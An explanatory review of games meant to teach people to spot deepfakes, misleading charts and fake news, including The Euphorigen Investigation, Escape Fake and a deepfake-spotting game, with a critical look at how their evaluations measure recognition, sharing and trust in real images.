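# Games that teach people to spot deepfakes and misleading charts, and whether they change what people share

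## What are misinformation games, and how are they supposed to protect players?

Misinformation games are meant to make their players harder to mislead. Most run in a web browser and take only minutes to play. Others are card games, classroom games or escape rooms, where a team solves linked puzzles against the clock to complete a story. The games are usually about written news. A few deal with deepfakes (images, videos or recordings made or altered by AI that pass as authentic) or with misleading charts, whose design, title or choice of data leads readers to a conclusion the data do not support.

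A player who learns to spot a fake face won't necessarily share less false content afterwards. The skill might fade, or might not work on a new kind of picture. Players might also keep the skill but not use it, because people scrolling through a feed may never stop to ask whether a picture is real. And some people share pictures they know are fake, as a joke or to score a political point. Judging these games therefore requires evidence about what players do as well as what they can recognise, but published studies most often report recognition.

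### Inoculation, from single arguments to general methods

Much of the theory behind the games goes back to William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois around 1960. McGuire thought that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. In this view, someone who has never heard a belief challenged is like a person raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has no defences. Hearing a weakened version of the opposing argument should therefore work like a vaccine.

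McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the idea on 168 students, using health beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth after every meal. In one condition, students read a message of about 600 words that mentioned two arguments against the belief and refuted both in detail, then read a full-strength attack on the belief. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 among students who read nothing on the issue and 9.94 among those who read only the attack. Among students who read the refutation first, it averaged 12.16 when the attack used the same two arguments, but 9.96 when it used new ones, about the same as with no defence. Adding arguments in favour of the belief raised the average against new arguments to about 11.25, and McGuire cited other experiments in which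 refutation alone gave some protection against new arguments. Still, the result suggests that a short lesson may not protect people against material it never mentioned.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students and replicated its basic finding. The attack came two to seven days after the treatment. Belief dropped by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among those who had read nothing beforehand, and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments.

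Inoculation means warning people about misleading content and showing them a weakened, explained example of it so that they resist the real thing later. Researchers call the first ingredient "threat", meaning that the person realises a belief is open to attack and so has a reason to defend it. The second, "refutational pre-emption", is the weak example together with its rebuttal. Prebunking is a wider term for any explanation of misleading content or methods that people receive before they encounter either. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes that writers sometimes also use the term for simple warnings and labels that lack the core ingredients of inoculation.

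McGuire's method needs a separate message for each belief, so it cannot keep up with a steady supply of new falsehoods. Psychologists therefore began to inoculate people against misleading techniques. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, showed some of their American participants an old cigarette advertisement that cited 20,679 physicians, and explained the trick of using "fake experts", people who look authoritative but know little about the subject. These participants then read about a petition in which more than 31,000 science graduates, nearly all without expertise in climate, denied that humans are disrupting the climate. People who saw only the petition estimated scientific agreement on human-caused warming at 44.5% on average, compared with 51.6% for those who had first read about the cigarette advertisement and 54.5% for those who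 saw neither text. Those average differences were not statistically significant. The result was clearer among strong supporters of free markets. The petition shifted their views most, and the explanation protected them even though it did not mention the petition.

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, called the prospect of protecting people against many false stories at once a "broad-spectrum vaccine". They reasoned that false stories vary but reuse the same tactics, so a person who knows the tactics should be able to resist stories that no fact-checker has reached yet.

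### Reading about a trick or performing it

Inoculation can be passive, where people read or watch an explanation, or active, where they work out or produce the misleading technique themselves. The short videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* are passive. Each one gives a warning, explains a technique such as scapegoating or the false dilemma, and then shows a harmless example, in one case a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. For active inoculation, McGuire had some participants write their own counterarguments, on the theory that thinking up arguments takes more mental effort and makes them easier to remember.

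Games have people learn by doing, but it is less clear than game designers tend to suggest that doing works better than reading. Henderson and Pallett reviewed 22 games in *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* and noted that earlier research has found evidence for both approaches. Fransen and colleagues report that the reading and writing versions in McGuire's first experiment gave the same results.

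The best-known active inoculation is *Bad News*, a free browser game that Roozenbeek and van der Linden developed with the Dutch media platform DROG and released in 2018. The player becomes a producer of fake news and tries to gather followers without losing credibility. The game presents a short text or an image, such as a headline or a meme, and the player chooses among several responses. Choices that a real producer of misinformation would make raise the player's follower count and credibility. Lying too blatantly or behaving like a responsible journalist lowers both. A player whose credibility reaches zero loses. Over about 15 minutes, the player earns six badges, one for each tactic: impersonating a person or organisation, stirring up emotion, widening the divide between groups, floating a conspiracy theory, discrediting critics, and trolling, which means baiting people into a reaction.

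Ten of the other 21 games that Henderson and Pallett reviewed share this design, in which a player moves through a fixed, text-based story while managing something such as followers or credibility. The theory spread less widely than the format. Only six of the 22 games have a publication describing how they create threat, which McGuire considered essential, and researchers measured threat for just four. The design is also somewhat roundabout, since players practise manipulating others in order to recognise manipulation. Researchers still dispute whether *Bad News* makes players better judges of news or merely more suspicious of it.

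### Methods of persuasion and visible flaws

*Bad News* teaches only methods of persuasion, whereas lessons on AI-generated images usually teach people to find visible flaws, such as a hand with six fingers, an earring on only one side, or a reflection that does not match the room. *Towards a New Science of Disinformation* (2022) describes an early exercise from the MIT Media Lab in which people saw two versions of a video and guessed which was fake. A player can do well at this without considering what the video might lead viewers to believe.

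Inoculation theory fits this kind of lesson only loosely. McGuire's treatment strengthened a belief that people already held by making them think of reasons for it. Fransen and colleagues argue that even lessons about manipulation techniques work differently, because people reject a message when they recognise the trick, without gaining new support for their own belief. They add that recognising a message as misleading may not stop it from influencing someone. A lesson about fake experts does at least teach people to argue that a long list of names is worthless if the people on it do not know the subject, and they can use that argument against a cigarette company or a climate petition. An image of a six-fingered hand contains no argument to refute, so a lesson about it teaches players where to look instead.

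A malformed hand shows that software made the picture, but it doesn't show that the accompanying claim is false. Real photographs can have false captions, and accurate articles can use AI-generated illustrations. Later versions of the software may also draw hands correctly, whereas misleading people with fake experts is a tactic that dates back at least to old cigarette advertisements.

Visual lessons borrow the format of inoculation, which is a warning followed by a harmless example with an explanation. In other respects they are closer to ordinary media literacy training, which *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* lists as a type of prebunking separate from inoculation. The title of one study of deepfake training, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), also uses the term "literacy".

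Misleading charts fall somewhere between visible flaws and methods of persuasion. Suppose a bar chart compares 52 with 54 and its vertical axis starts at 50. The second bar is twice as tall as the first, although the number is only 4% larger. Anyone can see the cut-off axis, but it still persuades by exaggerating the difference. A lesson can refute that impression by redrawing the chart from zero, which makes the gap nearly vanish. Lessons on chart tricks can therefore follow the inoculation method more closely than lessons on spotting malformed hands in fake images.

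### What the existing games cover

*The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026), the fullest survey of the field, found 54 games by searching academic literature, the open web and game stores. Few of them deal with pictures. Published studies exist for 30 of the games, and researchers measured learning quantitatively for 17 of those. The other 13 have interviews, playtests, mixed evaluations or only a description of the design. Inoculation theory underlies 26 of the 54 games (48%).

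News articles appear in 37 games (69%), and 21 of those use no other kind of material. Ten games include images, video or audio. Five contain video, and only one of those has a published study. Three deal with generative AI or deepfakes. The review has no category for charts, so it doesn't count the games that teach people to read them. *The Euphorigen Investigation*, an escape-room game with puzzles about faked images and misleading charts, is not on the list. The academic search dates from September 2025, so it misses later studies.

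This imbalance also affects the evidence, because researchers usually test players by asking them to judge headlines. Abed and colleagues question whether such tests measure the skills people need for videos, feeds and AI-generated material. Results from text-based games can show whether play changes judgement or sharing in general, but not whether someone who has learned to distrust an emotional headline will notice a synthetic face.

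### Four outcomes that studies often run together

Saying that a game worked can mean any of four things, and each can happen without the others. Players may recognise more fakes. They may feel more confident about spotting fakes, or more concerned about the problem. They may say in a survey that they would not share a false item, which researchers call a sharing intention. Or they may actually share less false content.

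The studies in the review by Abed and colleagues include measures of confidence, ability, willingness to share and actual sharing. After playing *Escape Fake*, an augmented-reality escape game, 45 trainee teachers felt more able to identify fake news, but their measured ability did not improve significantly. Players of *Harmony Square*, a game about political manipulation modelled on *Bad News*, said they were less willing to share manipulative posts. Evidence on actual behaviour is rare, but researchers recorded a fall in sharing among people who took *Spot the Troll*, a quiz about whether social media accounts are genuine. That fall could include true posts as well as false ones.

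Tests of recognition need both true and false items to measure discernment, the ability to tell them apart. Without both, a test can't distinguish discernment from response bias, a general tendency to give the same answer whatever the item. For example, someone who treats every unknown caller as a fraudster will catch every fraudster but also reject genuine callers. In a study of 373 people aged 15 to 25, players of a game called *SchlaWiener* and a comparison group who read a leaflet both got better at identifying fake news and worse at identifying real news. A test with only fake items would have shown only the improvement.

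Transfer is the use of a learned skill on new material or in a new setting. Someone who has learned to recognise fake bank emails and then spots a fraudulent text message about a parcel has transferred the skill. For a game about fake images to protect players, they have to apply what they learned to pictures they have never seen, made with software that may not have existed when the designers chose their examples. They also have to apply it outside the game, in a feed where no one has told them that some of the pictures are fake.

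## How does a puzzle game teach these skills, and what have its evaluations found?

*The Euphorigen Investigation* is a 45-minute game in which players encounter AI-generated faces, misleading charts and a deepfake video. A team at the University of Washington released it in 2021 as an online escape room because libraries wanted events they could run during the Covid lockdowns. The team added a printed, in-person version a year later. Libraries, schools and museums can host the game for free.

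### From three puzzles to a false video

The story is about Euphorigen, a fictional supplement that boosts brain activity. In the mission text that the designers showed at the NEXT Library Festival (2023), the very wealthy have taken it for years, and the government now wants to add it to the public water supply. An investigator friend doubts the manufacturer's claim that its trials succeeded. She has heard that a prominent scientist recorded a statement about it, and she asks the players to find the statement and spread the word.

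*Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) describes sessions in which teams of two to six people open a packet with three puzzles. In the first, they pick out misleading titles on bar charts. In another, they match headlines with descriptions of what each headline does. In the third, they decide which portraits in a set are AI-generated. The game offers some typical clues, such as mismatched accessories, extra teeth, and distortions in the hair or background.

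A team that gives the host all three answers moves on to a maths puzzle, which unlocks the web address of a video. In the video, the scientist says that Euphorigen failed its trials. The players must share the video to continue, and they usually think they have won once they do. They then learn from a message that it was a deepfake. The next puzzle uses a graph of how the video has spread since they shared it. Solving this puzzle leads to the real recording, in which the scientist calls Euphorigen safe and effective. The players complete the game by sharing that recording.

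The twist depends on what players already suspect. Coward, Devasia and Lee (2025) explain that the opening puzzles contain deliberately ambiguous information about the supplement. Players often take it as a sign of corporate wrongdoing because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The designers chose the characters with this bias in mind. In the *Euphorigen Investigation Localization Worksheet*, a form for adapting the game to other countries, they explain that Americans have little trust in government and some distrust of companies, but generally trust a scientist with no ties to either. As a result, players seldom question the first video. One library player said afterwards that the fake "matched what I expected to find". The plot may work less well elsewhere. Devasia and colleagues mention early sessions in Scandinavia, where players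 did not share Americans' distrust of government and reacted differently.

The government and the manufacturer turn out to be right about Euphorigen, so a player who distrusts every official claim will be wrong.

The team later worked with fans of the Korean pop group BTS on a second version, *The Galaxy*, which keeps the puzzles and plot structure but changes the story. Players are fans of WJ, a singer in the fictional group Planet5. The deepfake shows WJ accusing the group's management of mistreating him and announcing a solo tour, when in the real video he is happy in the group and looking forward to touring with the others. The fans needed less than ten hours of joint sessions to write a new plot, headlines, chart titles and video scripts.

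Another group, made up of four scholars of colour, used the same method to write *Bo$$BabyKoin*, about a celebrity who seems to endorse a digital currency. The game's video misleads because it stops just before the celebrity says the endorsement is a joke. Checking for visual flaws such as extra teeth would not reveal this, so the player needs to find the rest of the recording.

Every session is supposed to end with a debrief of about 15 minutes, led by a librarian, teacher or other host. The host asks whether players trusted Euphorigen at first, how they felt when they learned that the video was a deepfake, and whether they have ever believed something false on social media. Konzack and Coward, in *Transformative Play for Building Resilience to Misinformation*, cite games research suggesting that most of the learning happens in discussions like this one. If so, what players learn depends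 heavily on the host, and two groups that solve the same puzzles may learn different things.

### Why the designers play down skills

*Misinformation Escape Room*, a set of slides by Lee, Coward and Ashby for a 2022 librarians' webinar, lists three goals for their game, which has puzzles about fake faces and misleading charts. The first is to make people aware of techniques such as misleading charts, deepfakes and social media bots. The second is to have players reflect on their own biases and emotions, and on what happens when someone unknowingly shares a falsehood. The third is to change attitudes, so that players take misinformation more seriously and behave more cautiously on social media. "Improving skills is not a goal!" the designers wrote. *Escape rooms and other play-based activities for building resilience to misinformation*, a 2023 leaflet from Loki's Loop, the project behind the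 game, calls the approach "experiential rather than skills-based".

This view came partly from librarians, who told the team that their existing classes on searching and critical thinking had not been very effective against misinformation. *The Euphorigen Investigation*, a background document for libraries from the University of Washington Information School, reports that patrons wanted information that supported their views and had little interest in having them challenged. Librarians also wanted to avoid seeming to preach. People can argue about a fictional supplement without having to defend their politics.

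The reasoning is also psychological. People tend to believe that media messages influence others more than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. Someone who believes this has little reason to use even a good checking skill. Konzack and Coward argue that falling for a fake corrects the belief in a way that a lesson can't, because players discover their own vulnerability. They draw on the educational theorist Jack Mezirow, who held that adults change their outlook when an unsettling experience makes them question their assumptions. In their account, players have that experience when they learn that they have spread a deepfake, and they question their assumptions in the debrief.

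Unlike most inoculation, the game explains its main deception only after players have acted on it. The shock may still provide the "threat" that McGuire considered essential. But Devasia and colleagues deliberately distinguish their games from inoculation, partly because they are concerned that inoculation makes players more suspicious of everything.

The faces puzzle teaches, or at least introduces, a skill. Devasia and colleagues found that players particularly liked it, that almost every group thought it was hard, and that many had not known the clues before. But solving the puzzle is weak evidence that players can now recognise synthetic faces. They worked as a team, so one observant member could have supplied the answer. They also knew that some of the faces were fake and had time to study them. The designers raise this problem in the debrief by asking players whether they look at pictures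 this closely in real life.

### Sharing without a choice

The designers want people to be more careful about what they share, but a team can't continue the game without sharing the deepfake video, even if it suspects a trick.

Konzack and Coward use this restriction as a topic for the debrief. The host points out that players had no choice and asks how that compares with social media platforms, which are designed to encourage sharing. The question is reasonable, but the comparison is limited because people can still scroll past a video without penalty, even if a platform makes sharing easy and rewarding.

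The restriction also weakens the lesson about vulnerability. Several students who played the game for Devasia and colleagues said they would not have shared the video if the game had not required it. One added that the team already knew the video might be fake, as players might expect in a game about misinformation. These players can blame the rules for what happened, so they have less reason to reconsider their habits than players who made a real misjudgement by believing the scientist. The game responds to both groups in the same way, and a completed game does not show which players had doubts.

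The lessons players can learn about sharing mostly concern its consequences. They see the false video travel from person to person, and they have to trace it before they can put things right. Even this part is easier than in reality, because players can contact everyone who spread the deepfake. In the debrief, they are asked how that would have gone in real life.

For some people, a lesson about consequences may be more useful than practice in spotting fakes. One pop fan told Devasia and colleagues that they would send a possible deepfake to all their group chats straight away, so that friends could see it before someone took it down. Getting better at spotting synthetic faces would not change that decision, but a vivid sense of the harm might. The game doesn't let players practice making the decision, because they never have to weigh their doubts about a video against the wish to pass it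 on, or get to hold one back while they look for the original. A version that allowed teams to refuse could give them that practice, and would also let researchers count how many refused.

### What the library trials measured

The first evaluation took place in public libraries in Washington State in 2021. TASCHA, the University of Washington research group that ran it, listed its research questions in an announcement, *Libraries pilot ‘The Euphorigen Investigation’ escape room*. They included whether the game improves people's understanding of misleading data, computer-generated images, bots and deepfakes, and whether it changes attitudes and "potential behaviors".

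Cho, Coward and colleagues published the results in 2023. Librarians hosted 17 sessions at six locations for 80 patrons, whom they recruited through newsletters, websites and social media. The researchers recorded the games and discussions and grouped what people said by theme. Fifty patrons also filled in an optional survey after playing. The researchers concluded that players had encountered techniques new to them, especially deepfake images and videos. Players spoke of feeling vulnerable and of their responsibility for what they spread, and said that nobody can truly take back what they have shared. Many said people should be more careful.

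In *Escape Room Game Design Has Teaching Potential for Engaging With Misinformation Behaviors*, a critical review of the study by Cho and colleagues, the librarian Stephenson (2025) praises some of its design. The researchers trained librarians to host the sessions and stayed away themselves, which made them less likely to steer the players, and they used several locations, which brought in a wider range of people. Stephenson's main objection is to the missing data. Cho and colleagues did not publish the survey numbers because they considered 50 people too few to test for statistical significance, and they did not report how often players' remarks fitted each theme. They based their conclusions on hand-picked quotations without identifying the speakers, so readers cannot tell whether ten quotations come from ten people in different libraries or from one team.

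The sample size is a poor reason for withholding the numbers. Fifty answers may be too few to detect a small effect, but readers could still have learned whether 10 or 45 of the 50 players reported learning something. Players also took the survey only after the game, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. Without an earlier measurement or a comparison group, readers can't tell whether the answers reflect what the game taught or what library patrons who sign up for such an event already thought. Stephenson adds that the article leaves out the survey questions and doesn't describe the game or the librarians' training in enough detail for anyone to repeat the study.

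A national trial of the online version followed in 2022, with 211 players in 53 sessions at 10 libraries across the United States. That summer, the Information School told libraries that the game was "proving effective in achieving the learning goals", but noted that data analysis was still under way. Wedlake, Coward and Lee (2024) make a more limited claim in *How games can support misinformation education*. They report that the game and the debrief helped players reflect on how social media platforms work, on the psychology and emotions behind misinformation, and on their own behaviour online. They see literacy as something people practise in their daily lives and communities, so they were interested in how players made sense of the experience together.

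Recorded conversations are good evidence for that purpose. They show that strangers in a library will talk openly about how they were taken in, which may be hard to achieve with a lecture. They can't establish that players became better at recognising fakes or shared fewer of them. The 211 players' reactions also weren't independent, because sessions averaged four players and people heard each other's answers before giving their own.

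The comments that the designers presented at the NEXT Library Festival as "initial findings" have similar limits. Some describe a definite gain in knowledge. For example, one player had not known that fake profiles use deepfake images. Others are promises, such as one player's promise to double-check anything they shared, but people who have just spent 15 minutes discussing the dangers of misinformation with a librarian are likely to promise to be careful. One player whose comment is listed under "awareness" said, "I kind of always double check", which describes a habit they had before the game.

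In a later study, 123 people who had played *Euphorigen* or *The Galaxy* reported their confidence and concern but were not tested on whether they could recognise a fake. Coward and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied whether the games they designed with communities make players more resilient to misinformation.

### Testing knowledge and judgement in *Escape Fake*

Researchers have tested players more directly with *Escape Fake*, an augmented-reality game in which a phone or tablet displays virtual objects over the real surroundings. Players point the camera at five printed images, each of which opens into a virtual room. They have 25 minutes to clear the name of a bus driver accused on social media of human trafficking. They collect objects and solve riddles with help from a chatbot character called Hannah Lee May. One riddle requires a reverse image search, which means uploading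 a picture to find where else it has appeared, and players discover that someone altered the driver's photograph.

After each riddle, the clock stops and a multiple-choice quiz appears, with facts about how fake news works and how to check it. The game pauses because time pressure had interfered with learning in other educational escape rooms. *Euphorigen* has no pauses like this, and players do most of their reflecting in the debrief.

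In *Playing an Augmented Reality Escape Game Promotes Learning About Fake News*, Buchner (2024) tested the game on 28 pupils, with an average age of just under 15, at a German secondary school. The pupils answered questions before and after playing. Buchner did not use a control group, reasoning that researchers should find out whether a game has any effect before comparing it with something else. In *Can pre-service teachers learn about fake news*, Buchner and Höfler (2024) used nearly the same procedure with 45 trainee language teachers in Austria.

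Both studies tested knowledge with eight multiple-choice questions based on the game's content. One question was about the meaning of "hybrid fake", and the correct answer was a mixture of real and false information. To measure discernment, the researchers asked participants to rate the reliability of simulated social media posts on a seven-point scale. One fake post showed a vandalised playground and blamed migrants for the damage. The pupils rated four posts, three of them fake, and the teachers rated eight, six of them fake. The researchers reversed the ratings of the fake posts so that a higher score always meant a better judgement.

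| Measure | Buchner: 28 pupils, before and after | Effect size (d) | Buchner and Höfler: 45 trainee teachers, before and after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 8 | 3.61 to 6.04 | 1.34 | 4.38 to 7.02 | 1.32 |
| Judging posts, 1 to 7 | 5.62 to 5.84 | 0.39 | 5.48 to 5.46 | 0.02 |
| Critical attitude, 1 to 7 | 4.51 to 4.97 | 0.53 | 4.43 to 5.45 | 0.66 |
| Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.89 to 5.50 | 0.41 | 4.04 to 5.30 | 0.73 |

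The effect size d is the average change divided by a measure of how much the change varied from person to person. Buchner treats 0.4 as the threshold for a worthwhile effect in education. Knowledge rose by more than three times that amount in both groups. The pupils also became slightly better at judging the posts, but the teachers did not.

The knowledge gain is probably real but somewhat inflated. Only the test before the game offered "I do not know" as an answer. In the test afterwards, pupils who were unsure had to choose one of four options and would be right a quarter of the time by luck. Even if they had answered "I do not know" to every question they missed the first time, guessing would have added about 1.1 points, less than half of their 2.4-point gain.

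The pupils' small improvement in judging posts is more doubtful. It is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and it comes from four posts that the pupils had already seen before playing. Growing distrust could also explain it, and Buchner's combined score can't rule this out. If a pupil rated every post one point less reliable than before, the score would go up by one point on each of the three fakes and down by one on the real post, for an average gain of half a point. The actual gain was 0.22, so a general loss of trust of less than half a point would produce the whole improvement without any pupil getting better at telling real from fake.

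The trainee teachers' result is harder to dismiss, since a general loss of trust would have raised their score too. Buchner and Höfler suggest that the test may have been too easy, because the teachers already judged the posts accurately before playing. That is possible, but the pupils started with a slightly higher score and still improved, although on fewer posts. Buchner and Höfler also suggest that *Escape Fake* gives players no practice at sorting real posts from false ones.

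The scores for critical attitude also need careful interpretation. The questionnaire asked how often people do things such as looking at several sources before believing something, on a scale from "never" to "always". The teachers answered it at the start and end of a 45-minute class, most of which they spent playing. Their habits could not have changed in that time, so the higher scores must reflect what they intended to do or what they now thought was the right answer.

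### What the gap between knowledge and skill implies

The two *Escape Fake* studies suggest that players improve most at what a game has them practise. The in-game quizzes are multiple-choice questions about fake news with immediate feedback, and the knowledge test used multiple-choice questions on the same material. Rating a post's reliability is a different task. A player who has learned the term "hybrid fake" knows that a false story may contain some truth, but not necessarily which part of a post about a vandalised playground to doubt.

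Players of *MAthE*, a game about verifying news, reported a similar gap between knowing about verification tools and learning to use them. In a survey of 111 players, 70.9% said they had learned that such tools exist, according to Abed and colleagues, but only 50.9% said the game helped them learn to use the tools, and 39.1% said they understood the traces left by image manipulation. These are players' own estimates, and may be no more reliable than the trainee teachers' confidence.

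A person who has never heard of reverse image search will not use it, and one who does not know that software can invent a face has no reason to look closely at a profile picture. But people who know these things must also notice when to use that knowledge and use it correctly, which takes practice with a mix of real and fake examples and feedback on each answer. The faces puzzle in *Euphorigen* includes a short exercise of this kind, but *Escape Fake* has none for posts.

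Adding more instruction to an escape game may conflict with its other aims. Buchner cites an earlier experiment in which people learned more from an escape game when direct teaching came before it rather than after. A teacher could easily do this with *Escape Fake*. In *Euphorigen*, a lesson on deepfake videos beforehand would probably give away the twist and spoil the experience that the designers consider most important. A host who wants players to acquire the skill might do better to leave the game as it is and follow it with a separate exercise on new images.

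Even the large gains in knowledge may not require a game. Everyone in both *Escape Fake* studies played, so the studies cannot show whether the pupils and teachers would have learned the same facts from a two-page handout. Buchner also mentions other studies of educational games in which players learned nothing measurable, and one in which they did worse on the test afterwards.

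## Does a deepfake-spotting game work better than reading the same tips?

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Dominique Geissler, Claire Robertson and Stefan Feuerriegel, 2025, revised 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a deepfake game and written tips. In its main experiment, the game did worse than a written lesson that used the same pictures.

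The researchers recruited 1,200 adults in the United States and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of five short lessons. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them deepfakes and five real. Half of the deepfakes had gone viral, such as pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and the Pentagon in flames. The others came from image generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and the real photographs came from Flickr. Participants rated each image on a four-point scale from "definitely fake" to "definitely real" and said whether they would share it on social media. Two weeks later, they judged 15 new images. After exclusions, mostly for inattention or implausible completion times, the first session had 1,112 participants, and 764 of them returned for the second.

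### The same tips in three formats

Three of the lessons taught people to look for five kinds of error:

- anatomical errors, such as missing, extra or merged fingers
- stylistic errors, such as an unnaturally glossy look
- functional errors, such as objects that could not work as shown
- errors of physics, such as a reflection that does not match the scene
- sociocultural errors, such as a scene that is historically inaccurate or very unlikely to happen

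One group read only a description of each error. A second group also saw an AI-generated example of each error, with a sentence explaining what was wrong. In one example, a man is brushing his teeth in front of a mirror, but his reflection holds the toothbrush in the wrong hand.

The third group played the game. They saw the same five pictures, one at a time, with the general hint but without the sentence explaining the specific mistake, and had 30 seconds to click on the error. If they found it, a green circle appeared around it and they earned 10 points. If they clicked elsewhere, a red message told them to try again. The remaining time and score stayed on screen. At the end, players saw their total out of 50 with a comment. Those who scored 40 or 50 read "Impressive results!", while those who scored 0 or 10 read that spotting errors can be hard and gets easier with exposure.

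This game is much simpler than *Bad News* or *The Euphorigen Investigation*. It has no story, no roles and no decision about sharing. It is most like the faces puzzle in *Euphorigen*, except that people play it alone and against a clock.

The last two lessons left out the tips. The feedback group judged five real images and five deepfakes and learned after each answer whether it was right, but not why. Another group read a paragraph about how image generators learn from millions of example pictures.

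### How many deepfakes each group recognised

Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 600 new participants, of whom 561 remained after exclusions. They preregistered this repeat, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The table gives the average share of images each group judged correctly straight after the lesson.

| Group | Deepfakes, main experiment | Real images, main experiment | Deepfakes, repeat | Real images, repeat |
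|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Text | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Text with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Feedback only | 60.0% | 84.3% | 69.2% | 85.0% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 80.2% |

In the main experiment, only the two written lessons with tips produced a statistically significant improvement in recognising deepfakes. The game's advantage of 4.4 percentage points over no lesson could be chance, though the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes are consistent with a true gain of anywhere from about zero to nine points. In the repeat, the game group recognised significantly more deepfakes than the control group, with a difference of 9.2 points.

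Geissler and colleagues tested each lesson only against the control group, but their published figures can also be used to compare the game with the written lessons. The game group scored 8.6 points lower at recognising deepfakes than the group that read text with pictures (give or take about 4.4 points), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The game group scored only 3.1 points lower than the plain-text group, which could easily be chance. In the repeat experiment, the groups ranked in the same order, with smaller gaps. In both experiments, players also did slightly worse than plain-text readers at recognising real images. Neither experiment therefore gives any sign that the game taught more than reading did.

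The game also helped least with viral images, the kind of deepfake that people are most likely to see. In a further analysis of the main experiment, it raised recognition by less than 1 point for images that had gone viral, compared with about 8 points for those that had not. For text with pictures, the gains were about 11 points for viral items and 15 for the rest. People without a lesson already recognised more of the viral deepfakes, perhaps because many of these showed famous people or events that would have been major news. For example, people could doubt an image suggesting that Paris was covered in rubbish without looking for visual flaws such as a malformed hand.

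Older participants may have benefited more from playing. The game's advantage over no lesson grew by about 0.6 points with each additional year of age, and Geissler and colleagues suggest that game elements may make practice more engaging for older people. They examined 35 combinations of lesson and personal characteristic, so this result needs a separate test before anyone designs a game around it.

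After two weeks, none of the groups in the main experiment differed significantly from the control group. In a statistical model of both sessions, the text with pictures was about 5 points ahead of no lesson at that stage, and the game was about 3 points behind. In the repeat, the text with pictures still had a significant advantage after two weeks (77.5% against 68.9%), but the game (75.1%) did not. The effect of a single short lesson of any kind seems to fade quickly, and the only evidence of a lasting benefit is for the text with pictures.

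### Why the game may have taught less

People who played the click-on-the-error game learned less from the five pictures than people who read about them. The game has a sensible rationale, because it forces everyone to inspect the picture. Geissler and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 2% of participants used a systematic method, such as zooming in on parts of a picture, without being told to.

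The missing explanation is a likely reason. In the game, a green circle around the mirror showed where the mistake was, but the written lesson also explained that the wrong arm was holding the toothbrush. Readers could use that explanation to check reflections in other pictures, while players had to work it out from a general hint. Players who did not find the error in time may not even have learned where it was, since the circle appeared only after a correct click.

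The time limit may have made this worse. Players who had 30 seconds and could see their score had a reason to skip the hint and start clicking, while people reading the tips had no reason to hurry.

Players also practised a slightly different task from the one in the test. Every picture in the game was a deepfake with an error in it, so only the test required them to decide whether anything was wrong. Real photographs also contain odd shadows, awkward hands and cluttered backgrounds, and a player who has just earned points for finding something odd may count these as errors. Readers of the illustrated text saw only deepfakes too, but they earned no points for finding faults.

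Five pictures is also very little practice. The feedback group practised on ten and did no better than people without a lesson. Geissler and colleagues mention an earlier study in which feedback on 128 images improved people's judgement of AI-generated faces, although their accuracy stayed close to chance. More practice might help, but it seems unlikely to make up for a lack of explanation.

Geissler and colleagues suggest more broadly that games may teach more when people learn through the play itself. Their game added points and a timer to a set of tips to keep people motivated, whereas *Bad News* players learn by acting as a manipulator. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which a game of that kind worked better than a graphic. Their explanation is plausible, but role-playing games mostly teach methods of persuasion, and it isn't obvious what role would help someone notice a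 faulty reflection in a deepfake.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the game added a clock, points and a search for errors to the illustrated text and also removed its explanatory sentences. The result is evidence against this game and against the assumption that adding points improves a lesson. A version that showed the explanation after every picture, whether or not the player had found the error, might do as well as the text or better.

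### Did the lessons damage trust in real images?

Geissler and colleagues expected their lessons not to make people more suspicious of real photographs. They conclude in the abstract that the lessons improve recognition of deepfakes "while maintaining trust in real images". The statistics do not support such a firm conclusion.

An ordinary significance test can't show that a lesson did no harm, because a small or imprecise study may miss a real difference. The researchers therefore used equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is too small to matter. They set the limit at 5 percentage points in either direction. A lesson passed only if its whole confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) fell within that limit.

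None of the five lessons passed. For the game, the 95% interval in the first version of the paper ran from a gain of 1.7 points on real images to a loss of 7.0 points. For the text with pictures, it ran from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 8.4. The researchers classed these results as "undecided", which is right because the data fit both a lesson that does no harm and one that makes people reject an additional 7 or 8 of every 100 real photographs.

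The design made a clear answer difficult because each person judged only five real photographs per session, so a single mistake lowered their score by 20 points. The result for the illustrated text also depended on which answers the researchers counted. They normally left out answers about images that participants had seen before or that had not loaded properly. When they included these answers, the group that had read the illustrated text was significantly worse than the control group at recognising real images.

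The repeat study's results were clearer and less favourable to the game. Players recognised 74.8% of real images, compared with 83.3% in the control group. The interval for this loss ran from 1.2 to 15.8 points, so some loss is likely, but its size is uncertain. Players gained 9.2 points on deepfakes and lost 8.5 on real images, which looks more like greater suspicion of all images than a better ability to tell real from fake. The group given text and pictures gained 12.6 points on deepfakes and scored almost the same as the control group on real images, although its equivalence test was again inconclusive.

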